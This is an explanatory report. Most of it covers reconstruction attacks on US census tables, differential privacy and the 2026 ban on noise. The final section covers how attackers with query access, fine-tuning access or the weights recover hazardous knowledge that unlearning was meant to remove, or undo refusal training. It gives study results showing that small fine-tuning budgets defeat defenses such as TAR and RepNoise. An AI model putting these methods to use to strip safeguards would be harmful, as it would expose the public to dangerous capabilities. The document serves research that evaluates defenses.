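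The result for the commercial list also depends on information an outsider wouldn't have. The 908,000 people in that group are only those whom the list had placed in the correct block, and the team used confidential records to find them. Nearly two-thirds of the entries on the list disagreed with the census, so an outsider who used the whole list would have attached many records to the wrong names. The 95 percent figure therefore applies better to an attacker who already knows where a particular person lived in April 2010, such as a landlord or former spouse, than to someone working through a purchased list.

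Neither the attack nor the guessing methods used people's names to infer race. A guesser who knew surnames would probably do better than 20 percent on this group, since many surnames are much more common in one ethnic group than in others. The gap between the attack and the best possible guess is probably smaller than the table suggests. Even so, Abowd and colleagues argue that their results understate the total risk, because an attacker could use many more tables and recover other characteristics.

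Ruggles and Van Riper's most durable criticism is that an attacker "would have no means of determining if any particular inference was true." In a later reply to a critic, Ruggles wrote that a private investigator would give up after realizing that most of the reconstructed data were wrong. In blocks with only one solution, the attacker knows that the rebuilt records match the Bureau's swapped file (apart from exact ages), but can't tell whether the Bureau swapped a given household or whether the list of names correctly shows who lived there.

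Abowd and colleagues concede that an outside attacker would need a sample of people whose race and ethnicity were already known to measure the attack's accuracy. A small survey might provide that sample. An agency can also publish the accuracy itself, as the Bureau did with these precision rates. An attacker who knows the rates still can't be certain about any one person, but good odds are enough for many purposes, such as deciding which tenant to investigate.

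According to *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of disclosure control in the census, there is no documented case of anyone outside the Bureau using census data to reveal an identified person's responses. Jarmin and colleagues consider this weak evidence of safety. An attacker who profits from a breach has no reason to report it, and the Bureau generally doesn't confirm breaches that others report. IPUMS International, which supplies census records to researchers, even forbids its users to allege that they have identified someone.

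### Overcrowded households

Ruggles and Van Riper also doubted that anyone would go to so much trouble to learn a person's race, which is often available from voter registration records. The Bureau's team replied that race was only an example, and that similar attacks might reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or a household with more people than its lease allows.

*Quantifying Privacy Risks of Public Statistics to Residents of Subsidized Housing* (Steed, Qing and Wu, 2024) tested the last of these. Tenants in subsidized housing have told researchers they fear eviction if the authorities learn who lives with them, and some people leave children off their census forms because they fear landlords or government agencies. Federal housing guidelines suggest no more than two people should have to share a bedroom. The census tables give the number of households of each size in a block, and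 the housing department publishes figures on the number of bedrooms in each subsidized property.

Neither source shows which household lives in which apartment. But an attacker can use an integer-programming solver to check whether any arrangement matches both sources without exceeding two people per bedroom. If none does, at least one household must be over the limit. The researchers found this in 1,004 of 10,224 blocks with subsidized housing in 2010. Sixty-two of those 1,004 blocks had fewer than 15 subsidized households, so a landlord looking for violations would have few households to check.

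Steed and colleagues had no access to the confidential responses, so they measured the attack's accuracy on synthetic data, in which 44.9 percent of the blocks contained an overcrowded household. With no protection, the attack flagged 2,391 blocks, all correctly. With a simplified version of the Bureau's swapping applied to 10 percent of households, the attack flagged 1,532 blocks, 98 percent of them correctly. With noise similar to the 2020 protection, the attack flagged 6,703 blocks, 56 percent of them correctly, which is not much better than the 44.9 percent expected from picking blocks at random.

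Swapping therefore reduced the number of blocks the attacker could flag, but the remaining flags were still nearly always right. Identifying the overcrowded households was harder. Even without any protection, an attacker with a list of each household's number of bedrooms, race and ethnicity, and whether it included a child was right about roughly 66 percent of the households identified. Swapping barely changed that figure. The evidence about actual tenants is weaker, because census errors or a mismatched address could make a block look overcrowded when it isn't, and the synthetic data may not resemble real households closely enough. Steed and colleagues also acknowledge that a landlord might learn the same thing more easily from security cameras.

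In the synthetic data, only 3.4 percent of subsidized households were over the limit. The people most exposed by the Bureau's attack were also a small minority, about 1.2 percent of those on its better list. For that group, the attack made about 2.24 million more correct identifications than guessing the most common race and ethnicity did. Spread over the 267.8 million matches the attacker attempted nationally, these raise average precision by only 0.8 percentage points. A protection can therefore fail almost completely for a group this small without noticeably changing the national average.

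## What did differential privacy guarantee for the 2020 census, and why was its noise then banned?

The attack on the 2010 tables did the most harm to a few million people who were unlike their neighbors. Any replacement for swapping had to protect each of them, even from attackers with better data and faster computers than anyone had in 2010. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), the Census Bureau decided in 2017 that its older methods wouldn't be enough for the next census. It chose differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can change the probability of any published result.

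### The definition

Differential privacy is a property of the program that turns confidential records into published figures. The program has to use random numbers, so that the same records could lead to many different tables, some more probable than others. Let *x* and *x′* be two versions of the census that differ in one person's record, let *M* be the program, and let *S* be any set of tables it might produce. In the standard definition, which Christ, Radway and Bellovin (2022), in *Differential Privacy and Swapping*, quote, *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every *S*,

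Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *S*],

where e is about 2.718. If ε is zero, every table is equally probable whatever the person answered, so the tables reveal nothing about anyone and are useless. As ε grows, the two probabilities can differ more.

Suppose a block has one Asian resident, and the program adds a random integer *k* to the count of Asian residents, with probability proportional to e^(−ε|*k*|). With ε = 1, the published count is correct 46 percent of the time and off by one 34 percent of the time. If the published count is 3, the program added 2, which has a probability proportional to e⁻². If the resident had given another race, the true count would be 0 and the program would have had to add 3, which has a probability proportional to e⁻³. A published count of 3 is therefore e times as probable if she is Asian. Every other possible count gives either this ratio or its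 inverse, so the noise meets the definition with ε = 1.

Suppose an attacker knows everyone else's answers and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that she is Asian, or odds of 1 to 9. Bayes's rule multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is at most 2.718. The new odds are at most 2.718 to 9, a probability of 23 percent. If the published count had pointed the other way, the attacker's estimate could have fallen no lower than about 4 percent.

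### Why the attacker doesn't matter

The limit depends only on the probabilities built into the program, not on anything about the attacker. It held in the example even though the attacker already had every other answer in the block. A faster computer might help someone work out what the tables imply, but it can't change how likely the program was to produce them. The Bureau can even publish the program and its settings, as long as it keeps the random numbers secret.

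Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, contrast this with suppression, whose formal guarantee holds only against an attacker who knows what the agency published and nothing else relevant. If the attacker learns one withheld value from another source, perhaps years later, they may be able to work out an arbitrarily large part of the withheld table.

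The limit also holds after any further calculation that uses only the published figures. Suppose the attacker feeds the tables into a reconstruction solver. Each possible result corresponds to the set of tables that would produce it, and the definition already covers every set of tables, so running the solver cannot raise ε.

Separate releases do raise it, but predictably. If an agency publishes two sets of tables, each with ε = 1, the ratios multiply to e × e = e², and the attacker's 10 percent could become 45 percent. Because the values of ε add up, an agency can set a total budget and divide it among its tables. The same arithmetic applies to people with linked answers. Changing all the records of a family of four applies the ratio four times, so a family has weaker protection than one person.

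Differential privacy limits only what a person's own record adds, so it doesn't prevent guesses based on the neighborhood. The leave-one-out reasoning that the Bureau used to judge guesses likewise considered only what the person's own record added.

### The TopDown system

The Bureau's program for 2020 is called TopDown because it works from the whole country down to single blocks. For the redistricting data, it sorted the people in each block into 2,016 categories by race, ethnicity, voting age and type of residence (a household or one of seven kinds of shared quarters, such as prisons and dormitories). With 5.9 million blocks, this makes 11.9 billion counts, nearly all of them zero.

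TopDown sums these counts for block groups, tracts, counties, states and the nation. At each level, it then adds random whole numbers to the counts and to selected totals, producing what the Bureau calls noisy measurements. The random numbers follow a bell curve, which Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues found gave substantially more accurate results than the type of noise in the example above.

Some noisy measurements are negative, and a state's noisy total won't equal the sum of its counties' totals. TopDown corrects both problems in a second stage. It fits non-negative whole numbers to the national measurements as closely as possible, divides them among the states so that the sums agree, and continues down to the blocks. It then writes one artificial record per person, and the Bureau's ordinary software makes the published tables from those records.

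The repairs don't weaken privacy, since they use only figures that already carry noise, but they reduce accuracy. Noise is as likely to lower a true count of zero as to raise it, but the published count can't be negative, so any error must be upward. Because the counts have to add up to the total for the larger area, overcounting tiny groups leads to undercounting bigger ones.

The more detailed tables that followed were produced in separate runs for people and for homes. *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census Demographic and Housing Characteristics File* (Cumings-Menon, Ashmead and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that some blocks still have occupied homes but no residents.

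The Bureau published three kinds of figures without noise: the total population of each state, the number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of occupied shared quarters in each block. The Constitution requires a count of each state's people to divide seats in the House of Representatives. The Bureau already gives local governments block-level address counts so they can check its address list.

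Neither the guarantee nor the privacy budget covers figures published without noise. If an attacker knows which block someone lives in, and the tables show that the block has no nursing home, the attacker can tell that the person doesn't live in one. That disclosure seems harmless, but *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of the system's effects on redistricting, described the overall privacy guarantees as "poorly understood."

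### The budgets

The Bureau raised its privacy-loss budget several times before the release. Cumings-Menon and colleagues explain that the developers mostly started from accuracy targets collected from users and looked for the smallest budget that would meet them. Most of the feedback was about accuracy, not confidentiality.

The values for the file on people come from the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) and a June press release (Census Bureau, 2021). The last two columns follow from the definition.

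| Stage | ε for people | Largest ratio, e^ε | Highest belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four test releases | 4.0 | 55 | 86% |
| Test release, April 2021 | 10.3 | 29,700 | 99.97% |
| Final redistricting data | 17.14 | 27.8 million | 99.99997% |

The final version had a separate budget of 2.47 for housing units, which brought the official total to 19.61. At the remaining 17.14, the definition would allow a one-in-a-million suspicion about someone to rise to about 97 percent, so it guarantees an individual almost nothing.

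The formula describes the worst case, however, and with bell-curve noise the worst case is very rare. No finite ε always holds for such noise, so the Bureau quotes ε with a second number, δ, an upper limit on the probability that ε fails to hold, which it set at one in ten billion. For its own accounting, the Bureau uses another measure, ρ, which was 2.56 for people in the redistricting data. A typical release multiplies an attacker's odds by at most about e^2.56, or 13, even if the attacker knows everyone else's record. That could raise a 10 percent belief to 59 percent, a real loss of privacy that still leaves the attacker far from certain.

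The redistricting tables were only the first product. *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2026), a chapter from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the total for all the main 2020 products at ρ = 55.37, or ε = 126.78. The corresponding ratio is about 1 followed by 55 zeros. This total covers an attacker who could perfectly combine every table about every characteristic, and the budget for any single characteristic is much smaller. Even so, the formula alone was not enough to defend the 2020 system. The Bureau also needed evidence from actual attacks, and it gave the results of attacks on its test releases to the committee that set the budgets.

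### Attacking the alternatives

Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 system to the 2010 responses, using the final settings for the detailed tables, and repeated their attack. They also tested two experimental forms of swapping, one that swapped 5 percent of housing units and one that swapped 50 percent. The table shows the results for people unlike their neighbors, who were the most exposed to the original attack.

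| Protection | Precision, commercial list | Precision, list taken from the census | Correct identifications, list taken from the census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping as used in 2010 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 2,301,000 |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 98.2% | 97.4% | 3,111,000 |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 76.4% | 77.9% | 1,568,000 |
| The 2020 system | 21.7% | 21.8% | 147,000 |

Under the 2020 system, the attack did barely better than guessing in proportion to the block's makeup. Using the better list, it also found a candidate record for only 671,000 of the 3.4 million people in the group, down from 2.4 million under the 2010 protections. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, only 8 percent of the rebuilt records agreed with a real response, compared with 74 percent before.

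Swapping half of all homes still left the attacker correct about three-quarters of the time. Abowd and colleagues report that this swap also made most statistics far less accurate than the 2020 system did. The experiment was not an entirely fair test of swapping, though. Its 5 percent swap protected people less well than the Bureau's actual swapping in 2010, apparently because it gave no preference to small blocks. A 50 percent swap that concentrated on unusual households might have done better.

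The test also covers only one kind of attack, which used the published tables and the artificial records behind them. The Bureau has since released the noisy measurements, which contain information that the repairs removed from the tables. The formula does cover an attacker who uses the measurements, but at these budgets it rules out very little.

### Swapping in formal terms

Swapping involves chance as well, so one can ask what ε it would have. Bailie and colleagues analyzed a tidier version of the 2010 procedure. It picks each household with probability *p* and shuffles the locations of the chosen households among those of the same size in the same state. They proved that, for *p* up to one half,

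ε ≤ ln(*b* + 1) − ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *b* is the number of households in the largest matching group. For swap rates of 2 to 4 percent, which earlier research had reported for 2010, this gives an ε between 18.29 and 19.

That is slightly below the official 19.61 for the redistricting data and far below 126.78 for all the main products. It also covers every table the Bureau could make from the swapped file, whereas each new 2020 product adds to the total. The attack did far better against the 2010 protections than against the new ones, even though comparing the numbers alone would make the 2010 protections look stronger.

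Most of the discrepancy comes from the figures that swapping leaves exact. Swapping households within a state changes no state or national statistic, and swapping households of the same size doesn't change how many households of each size a block has. The ε for swapping limits only what an attacker can learn beyond these exact figures. Publishing additional exact figures can lower ε, because less remains to protect. At a swap rate of 5 percent, Bailie and colleagues got ε values from 12.31 to 19.38 by changing only how narrowly the procedure matched households.

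The two numbers also differ in that the one for swapping applies to households and allows no exceptions, while the one for 2020 applies to individuals and allows for δ. The Bureau's actual procedure in 2010 didn't meet the strict definition. A value of ε therefore means little unless the agency also states whose record may change, which figures are exact and how it measures the difference between outputs.

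### Suppression

Abowd and colleagues also considered returning to suppression, using rules adapted from the 1980 census. Applied to the 2010 data, these rules would have blanked up to 83.8 percent of the cells in the four main redistricting tables and withheld up to 87.7 percent of those tables at block level. They would also have withheld 38.7 percent of the other block-level tables.

This would make redistricting impossible. States draw districts of nearly equal population by combining census blocks, and when the Bureau publishes the data, nobody knows where the new boundaries will run. The Bureau knew about this problem in 1980, and it was one of the main reasons the Bureau adopted swapping in 1990.

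Even these losses wouldn't have guaranteed protection. If a table gives a total and every count but one, anyone can find the missing count by subtraction. An agency therefore has to withhold other counts as well, a practice called complementary suppression. The 1980 rules didn't require this, so rules that provably protected unusual people would have had to withhold still more.

The argument is convincing for block-level redistricting data, but it applies less widely than it appears to. The paper tested one set of rules, and most statistics don't need to cover areas as small as a block. The paper also didn't test coarsening as an alternative, which the government later came to prefer.

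### Complaints about accuracy

The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) supported the new system's aim but found that it had substantially delayed the data, led to sizable cuts in what the Bureau published and lowered the quality of some of what remained. The National Congress of American Indians worried about the effect on small populations. Alabama sued, arguing in part that the noise would make the data unusable for redistricting. According to Christ and colleagues, the state lost on legal grounds and had withdrawn the suit by September 2021, so no court ruled on the quality of the data.

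For redistricting, the Bureau aimed to keep the share of the largest racial or ethnic group within five percentage points of its true value in at least 95 percent of areas. In tests on 2010 data, the final settings met this target for towns with as few as 200 to 249 people and for block groups with as few as 450 to 499. Data for single blocks were much less accurate. Only about 4 percent of the privacy budget for data on people went to block-level measurements, and the Bureau refused requests for nearly perfect block counts because they would have defeated the system's privacy protection.

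Many critics measured the errors by comparing noisy data with the published 2010 tables, which swapping had already altered. Christ and colleagues point out that such a comparison shows a difference without showing which version is closer to the truth. They also proved that random swapping distorts the places that differ most from the population as a whole. If a program replaces a fraction κ of a block's records with random records from the whole population, a group's share of the block moves on average by

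κ × |β − α|,

where α is the group's share in the block and β its share in the population. In a block that is 60 percent Asian, within a population that is 5 percent Asian, replacing a tenth of the records lowers the Asian share by 5.5 points. The Bureau swapped whole households within a state, so its real errors would have been different. In experiments on synthetic data, Christ and colleagues found that differentially private noise represented minorities about as accurately as swapping and protected people better. They left out TopDown's repairs, however, which cause some of its worst errors.

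Ballesteros, Dwork and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census*, rebuilt the swapping procedure as well as they could from public documents. They found that it, too, could cause large errors in rural areas. Swapping also appeared to bias the results of one method that courts use in voting rights cases to estimate how racial groups vote, and the bias ran in the opposite direction from that of differential privacy. Researchers had mostly treated the swapped tables as exact, and they couldn't correct for the errors because the Bureau kept the details of the procedure secret. For 2020, the Bureau published the code, the settings and the noisy measurements, so researchers can at least estimate the size of the errors.

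### The 2026 order

On June 4, 2026, the Census Bureau's parent department, the Department of Commerce, ended this approach. *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), or DAO 216-26, bans noise infusion, which it defines as adding random values to certain entries in a dataset, in every statistical product of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It makes coarsening the preferred method and allows suppression only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness.

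The Census Bureau reads the ban as covering both swapping and synthetic data, although swapping might seem to be allowed under the order's definition because it exchanges real values without adding any. This reading rules out the main protections used for every census from 1990 to 2020.

The order makes "accurate and objective information" the Department's primary objective and commits the Department to balancing it with confidentiality. It declares any use of noise inconsistent with Department policy. It does not discuss reconstruction or specify how the agencies should test the permitted methods. The Bureau attributes the change to concerns that noise had made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy, and calls the order "a positive shift".

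The complaint about trust has some merit. A block with occupied homes and no people looks like a mistake, and a user who sees one may reasonably doubt the rest of the table. A range such as "10 to 19 residents" is less precise than a single number, but it is true.

A week after the order, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines objected in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that taking away useful tools doesn't remove the underlying tradeoffs. Vague figures, such as ranges, can be worse than noisy ones for many purposes. A planner who adds up 100 blocks, each with 10 to 19 residents, learns only that the total is between 1,000 and 1,900. If each block instead had a single count with an independent random error of about 2, the errors would mostly cancel and the total would typically be off by about 20.

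The agency could also publish the total, but each extra table gives an attacker more to combine, and coarsening has no equivalent of ε to keep track of the combinations. Coarsening can protect people if the categories and areas are large enough, but the agency has to show this for each set of tables, against whatever attacks it can think of.

The Bureau accepts that the allowed methods can reduce the amount and detail of the data it publishes, especially for small areas and small groups. Wang (2026), in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, reported for NPR that the losses might include redistricting data.

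By August 2026, the Bureau had announced that the Quarterly Financial Report would return to suppression, which it had used before. The American Community Survey, the Bureau's large annual survey of households, would change gradually and comply fully by 2029. The Bureau was looking for another way to protect County Business Patterns, which had historically used noise. Some employment statistics would keep their noise for now, because agreements with the states that supply the data require it.

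The ban has other gaps. It does not apply to existing products, including the 2020 census. The Bureau may still make new tables from internal files that already contain noise, as long as it adds no more. Outside researchers who use confidential data, and Bureau employees who publish papers in their own names, may also use other methods.

For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to release a trial product in mid-2027 and ask for public comment. Redistricting will be the hardest case, because states need counts for individual blocks. The order doesn't override any statute, so the Bureau must still meet its legal duty of confidentiality without the two methods it has used for block-level data since 1990.

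## What can an adversary recover with queries, fine-tuning or the weights?

Everyone who attacked the 2010 census could use the same published tables. People attacking an AI model may have query access, fine-tuning access or the weights, depending on how the developer releases it. Once they have the weights, the main limit is how much training data and computation they can get.

An attacker with more access can do nearly everything that an attacker with less access can. For example, someone who has the weights can also run the model locally and query it. Most unlearning methods hold up fairly well against queries but fail quickly against fine-tuning.

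### Queries

Every public chatbot gives its users query access. The developer can still filter the answers, close suspicious accounts and replace the model when someone finds a weakness.

Testers can't try every prompt, so a harmful prompt that works may exist even if their search doesn't find one. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe.

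Their experiment compared prompt attacks with attacks that tamper with the model itself, using the same models for both. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge. They saved eight versions from each method at equal intervals during unlearning and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models. They tried eleven attacks on these models. Five changed only the prompt. Of the other six, two disturbed the model's activations, one deleted some of its weights and three fine-tuned it, in one case on harmless encyclopedia text.

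To pick the best version from each method, they computed an unlearning score:

score = (fall in hazardous biology − fall in general ability) / (original biology score − 25%).

General ability is a weighted average of three tests, with half the weight on a test of written answers. A score of 1 means the model can only guess at hazardous biology questions and has lost no general ability. Representation rerouting cut the biology score from 70 to 26 percent and general ability by about one point, so its score is (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96.

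The table shows each model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

| Method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |
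| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| Representation noising (RepNoise) | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |

For five of the eight methods, the best prompt attack gained only one or two points. A developer that used representation rerouting and kept the model on its own servers could fairly say that the five prompt attacks recovered almost nothing, but the same statement would be badly misleading if the developer published the weights.

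The prompt tests were harsher than real query access because two of the five attacks used calculations on the model's weights to design their prompts, which an ordinary customer couldn't do. But they were also milder, because each attack had only a single turn of conversation. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, cite earlier work in which RMU held up well against many automated attacks but failed against prompts written by people.

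The format of a question sometimes affects how much an adversary can recover by querying a model. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the first published version of TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The resulting model scored about 25 percent on the standard WMDP test, which looks only at the letter the model rates most probable. Qi and colleagues also asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format and had the full answers read separately by people and by another AI model. The score was above 45 percent in both cases.

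TAR's developers had meanwhile found biology text in the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities. They removed it and released a second version. This version didn't improve when the format changed, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense.

### Fine-tuning through a service

With a fine-tuning service, a customer uploads examples, the developer trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer queries that copy. OpenAI opened such a service for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023 and for GPT-4o a year later.

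The developer keeps some control over the result because it can reject training data, add its own safety examples, or test and repair the model before the customer uses it. Li and colleagues relied on this control when they proposed rerunning RMU after each customer's fine-tuning. But Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that attackers can design training data that passes a provider's checks and still produces a harmful model. According to earlier work that Che and colleagues cite, as few as ten training examples were enough to overcome GPT-3.5's refusals.

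That result concerns refusal. The evidence on unlearned models comes from researchers who fine-tuned copies they held themselves, with no provider checking the data. Still, a customer could easily order as little training as Che and colleagues used. They allowed at most 128 examples and 16 steps, where a step is one update to the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. Within those limits, they recovered more than 30 percentage points from every method that had preserved the model's general ability. A single step recovered more than 25 points on six of the eight methods.

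Only TAR resisted, but it left the model barely able to write. The model scored 12 percent on the test of written answers, compared with 78 percent for the original model.

The training texts were biology papers, so some of the improvement could have come from new learning. But 128 excerpts seem unlikely to teach a model most of what it had lost, and a single training step seems even less likely to, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

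A provider might do better by limiting what customers can train on. Hossain and colleagues tested two defenses against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2 percent harmful data. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant and useful answers. The Booster defense reduced the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against a full-strength attack, every defended model in the comparison scored at least 0.82. A provider can enforce a limit on harmful data if its filters can recognize that data, but no one can limit what a person who has the weights trains on.

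### Weights that can be read and altered

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a closed model's weights may leak or be stolen. The developer's output filters, monitoring and account bans then no longer apply. Even without training the model further, the holder can study its activations, change them while it runs, delete weights or compress the model.

Researchers often look for knowledge inside a model with a probe, a small program trained to read a piece of information from the model's activations. Deeb and Roger report that probes do poorly on RMU models, although the right prompts still get the knowledge out, so a probe's failure is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

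Altering activations works better against some models than others. In TamperBench, one such attack made models with 7 to 8 billion parameters only mildly more harmful, while fine-tuning increased their harmfulness much more. But developers can't concentrate on fine-tuning alone, because Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that defenses built to withstand it can fail against simpler interventions.

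### Weights, training data and computation

An attacker who also has data and computing power can train the model until the budget runs out. With enough biology papers, the attacker can teach the model biology whether or not it still knows the subject. This makes ordinary relearning tests hard to interpret. If a model regains its old score after 1,000 training steps, the training may have uncovered knowledge that was never removed, or it may have taught that knowledge again.

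Deeb and Roger designed a test to tell these apart. They randomly split the facts that a method was supposed to remove into two groups, fine-tune the model on the first group, and ask it about the second. The facts have to be independent, so that learning some doesn't help anyone guess the others.

Suppose the removed facts are the years of historical events, including the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. The attacker fine-tunes the model on the years of other events, none of which reveals when the WHO was founded. If the model then answers 1948, the year must already have been in its weights. Unlearning had only made the model answer such questions badly in general, and the fine-tuning reversed that.

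Their definition of removal is stricter than the test. Let *Y* be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let *θ′* be the weights after unlearning. The method has fully removed the answer if

*I*(*θ′*; *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, had the true answer been 1949, the process would have been just as likely to produce the same weights. This is the condition that differential privacy sets when ε is zero, applied to one fact instead of one person's record.

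Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger measured a recovery rate instead:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts) / (original model's accuracy on them),

with both models fine-tuned on the first group beforehand. They used 628 facts for training and 157 for the test, and repeated each experiment with a different held-out group. The model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Three of their datasets covered things it had learned in its original training: years of twentieth-century events, general knowledge, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They tried RMU, gradient difference (which pushes a model away from the unwanted text) and training on wrong answers.

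The recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method on all three datasets, when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent. But a model that guesses among four options still scores 25 percent, so if the original model scored 65 percent, perfect removal would give a recovery rate of about 38 percent, not zero. A recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of about 57 percent, which is about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score.

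Stronger unlearning didn't prevent recovery. On the dataset of years, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the material it was meant to preserve fell to 25 percent, but fine-tuning still restored much of the accuracy on the held-out years.

They also checked that a model couldn't learn the answers from the test itself. They invented names and birthdays, then took a model that had never seen them and trained it on some of the pairs. It scored at most 31.2 percent on the rest, not far above guessing.

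When Deeb and Roger first taught a model these birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied the unlearning methods, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35 percent for the other two methods, which seem to have removed most of the information. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. This concern applies to much of the field, because researchers often test unlearning on invented facts that they have just taught the model.

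In a further check, they made sure the knowledge was present. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half. Unlearning lowered accuracy on those birthdays to 35 percent, and the test raised it back to 83 percent.

The test can therefore show that knowledge is hidden, but not that it is absent. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some facts might not uncover the others. The test also needs facts that don't depend on one another. A skill such as writing code is hard to divide into independent pieces, and many of the capabilities that worry developers are skills.

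### Defenses that failed when others tested them

By 2024, researchers had begun to design methods to survive fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues examined two of the best known, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's developers tested their method against 28 attacks and reported that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

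Qi and colleagues used only the types of attack that each team had said its method could withstand. For RepNoise, they used the original model, code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the training examples, which the RepNoise team had kept fixed. They ran each attack five times, shuffling the examples differently each time. At two of the training settings, the worst of the five runs left the model about as harmful as one with no defense.

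TAR failed in the same way. Its developers reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the model's score on hazardous biology to about 45 percent. When Qi and colleagues repeated each attack five times, the best run of each scored above 60 percent, close to the original model's score. Slightly changing the training settings, or using standard training software instead of the developers' own, made the attacks succeed more consistently.

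Part of the problem was that TAR's developers summarized their results as an average over all 28 attacks, although an attacker can choose the method that works best. Twenty of the attacks were variations of the same fine-tuning on the same dataset. Only two were of the most effective kind, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and trains a small add-on to the model. The average hid TAR's weakness to these attacks, just as the national average in the census attack hid what happened to people unlike their neighbors.

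TAR had also damaged the model more than the first tests showed. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the original model got 74.4 percent right, and the model treated with the second version of TAR got 4.8 percent.

According to Hossain and colleagues, papers that propose defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, whereas a review of independent tests found that the best defenses withstood several hundred.

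### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

TamperBench tries to standardize testing across teams by applying the same attacks to every model. Its main comparison covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five that had been hardened against tampering. For each model and attack, the software tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, an attack can produce a model that complies with every request but is too damaged to be useful. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59 to 18 percent on that test when the researchers maximized harmfulness alone.

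None of the 21 models withstood all nine attacks. The most effective attack on each model produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1. Larger models did no better in smaller trials, where Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93. TAR again helped partially, lowering the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the untampered model's score on the general test from about 45 to 18 percent.

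The benchmark measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, so these results don't show how much removed knowledge an attacker could recover. They do show that the defenses that failed in 2024, including TAR, still fail when many settings are tested in the same way.

### Damage that looks like resistance

A model may also fail to relearn because unlearning has broken it. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, gave eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same amount of retraining and recorded how much accuracy each regained on hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

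They also measured how unlearning had changed each model internally. For every weight *i*, they computed

*F*ᵢ = average over a set of texts of (∂*L*/∂*θ*ᵢ)²,

where *L* is the model's prediction error and *θ*ᵢ is the weight. This shows how sensitive the error on those texts is to a small change in that weight. Comparing all these values before and after unlearning gives a percentage shift,

shift = 100 × ‖*F* − *F′*‖ / ‖*F*‖.

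They calculated it for the hazardous texts, for harmless texts on the same subjects and for ordinary encyclopedia text. The eleven models fell into three groups.

| Effect of unlearning on the model | Models | Accuracy regained (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no change | 3 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Large change on hazardous texts, small change on ordinary text | 5 | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Large change on ordinary text too | 3 | 0.0 to 1.2 |

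The model treated with RMU regained 27 points, so the hazardous knowledge could still be recovered. RMU's shift was 7 percent on the hazardous texts and 0.2 percent on ordinary text, so it had left most of the model unchanged.

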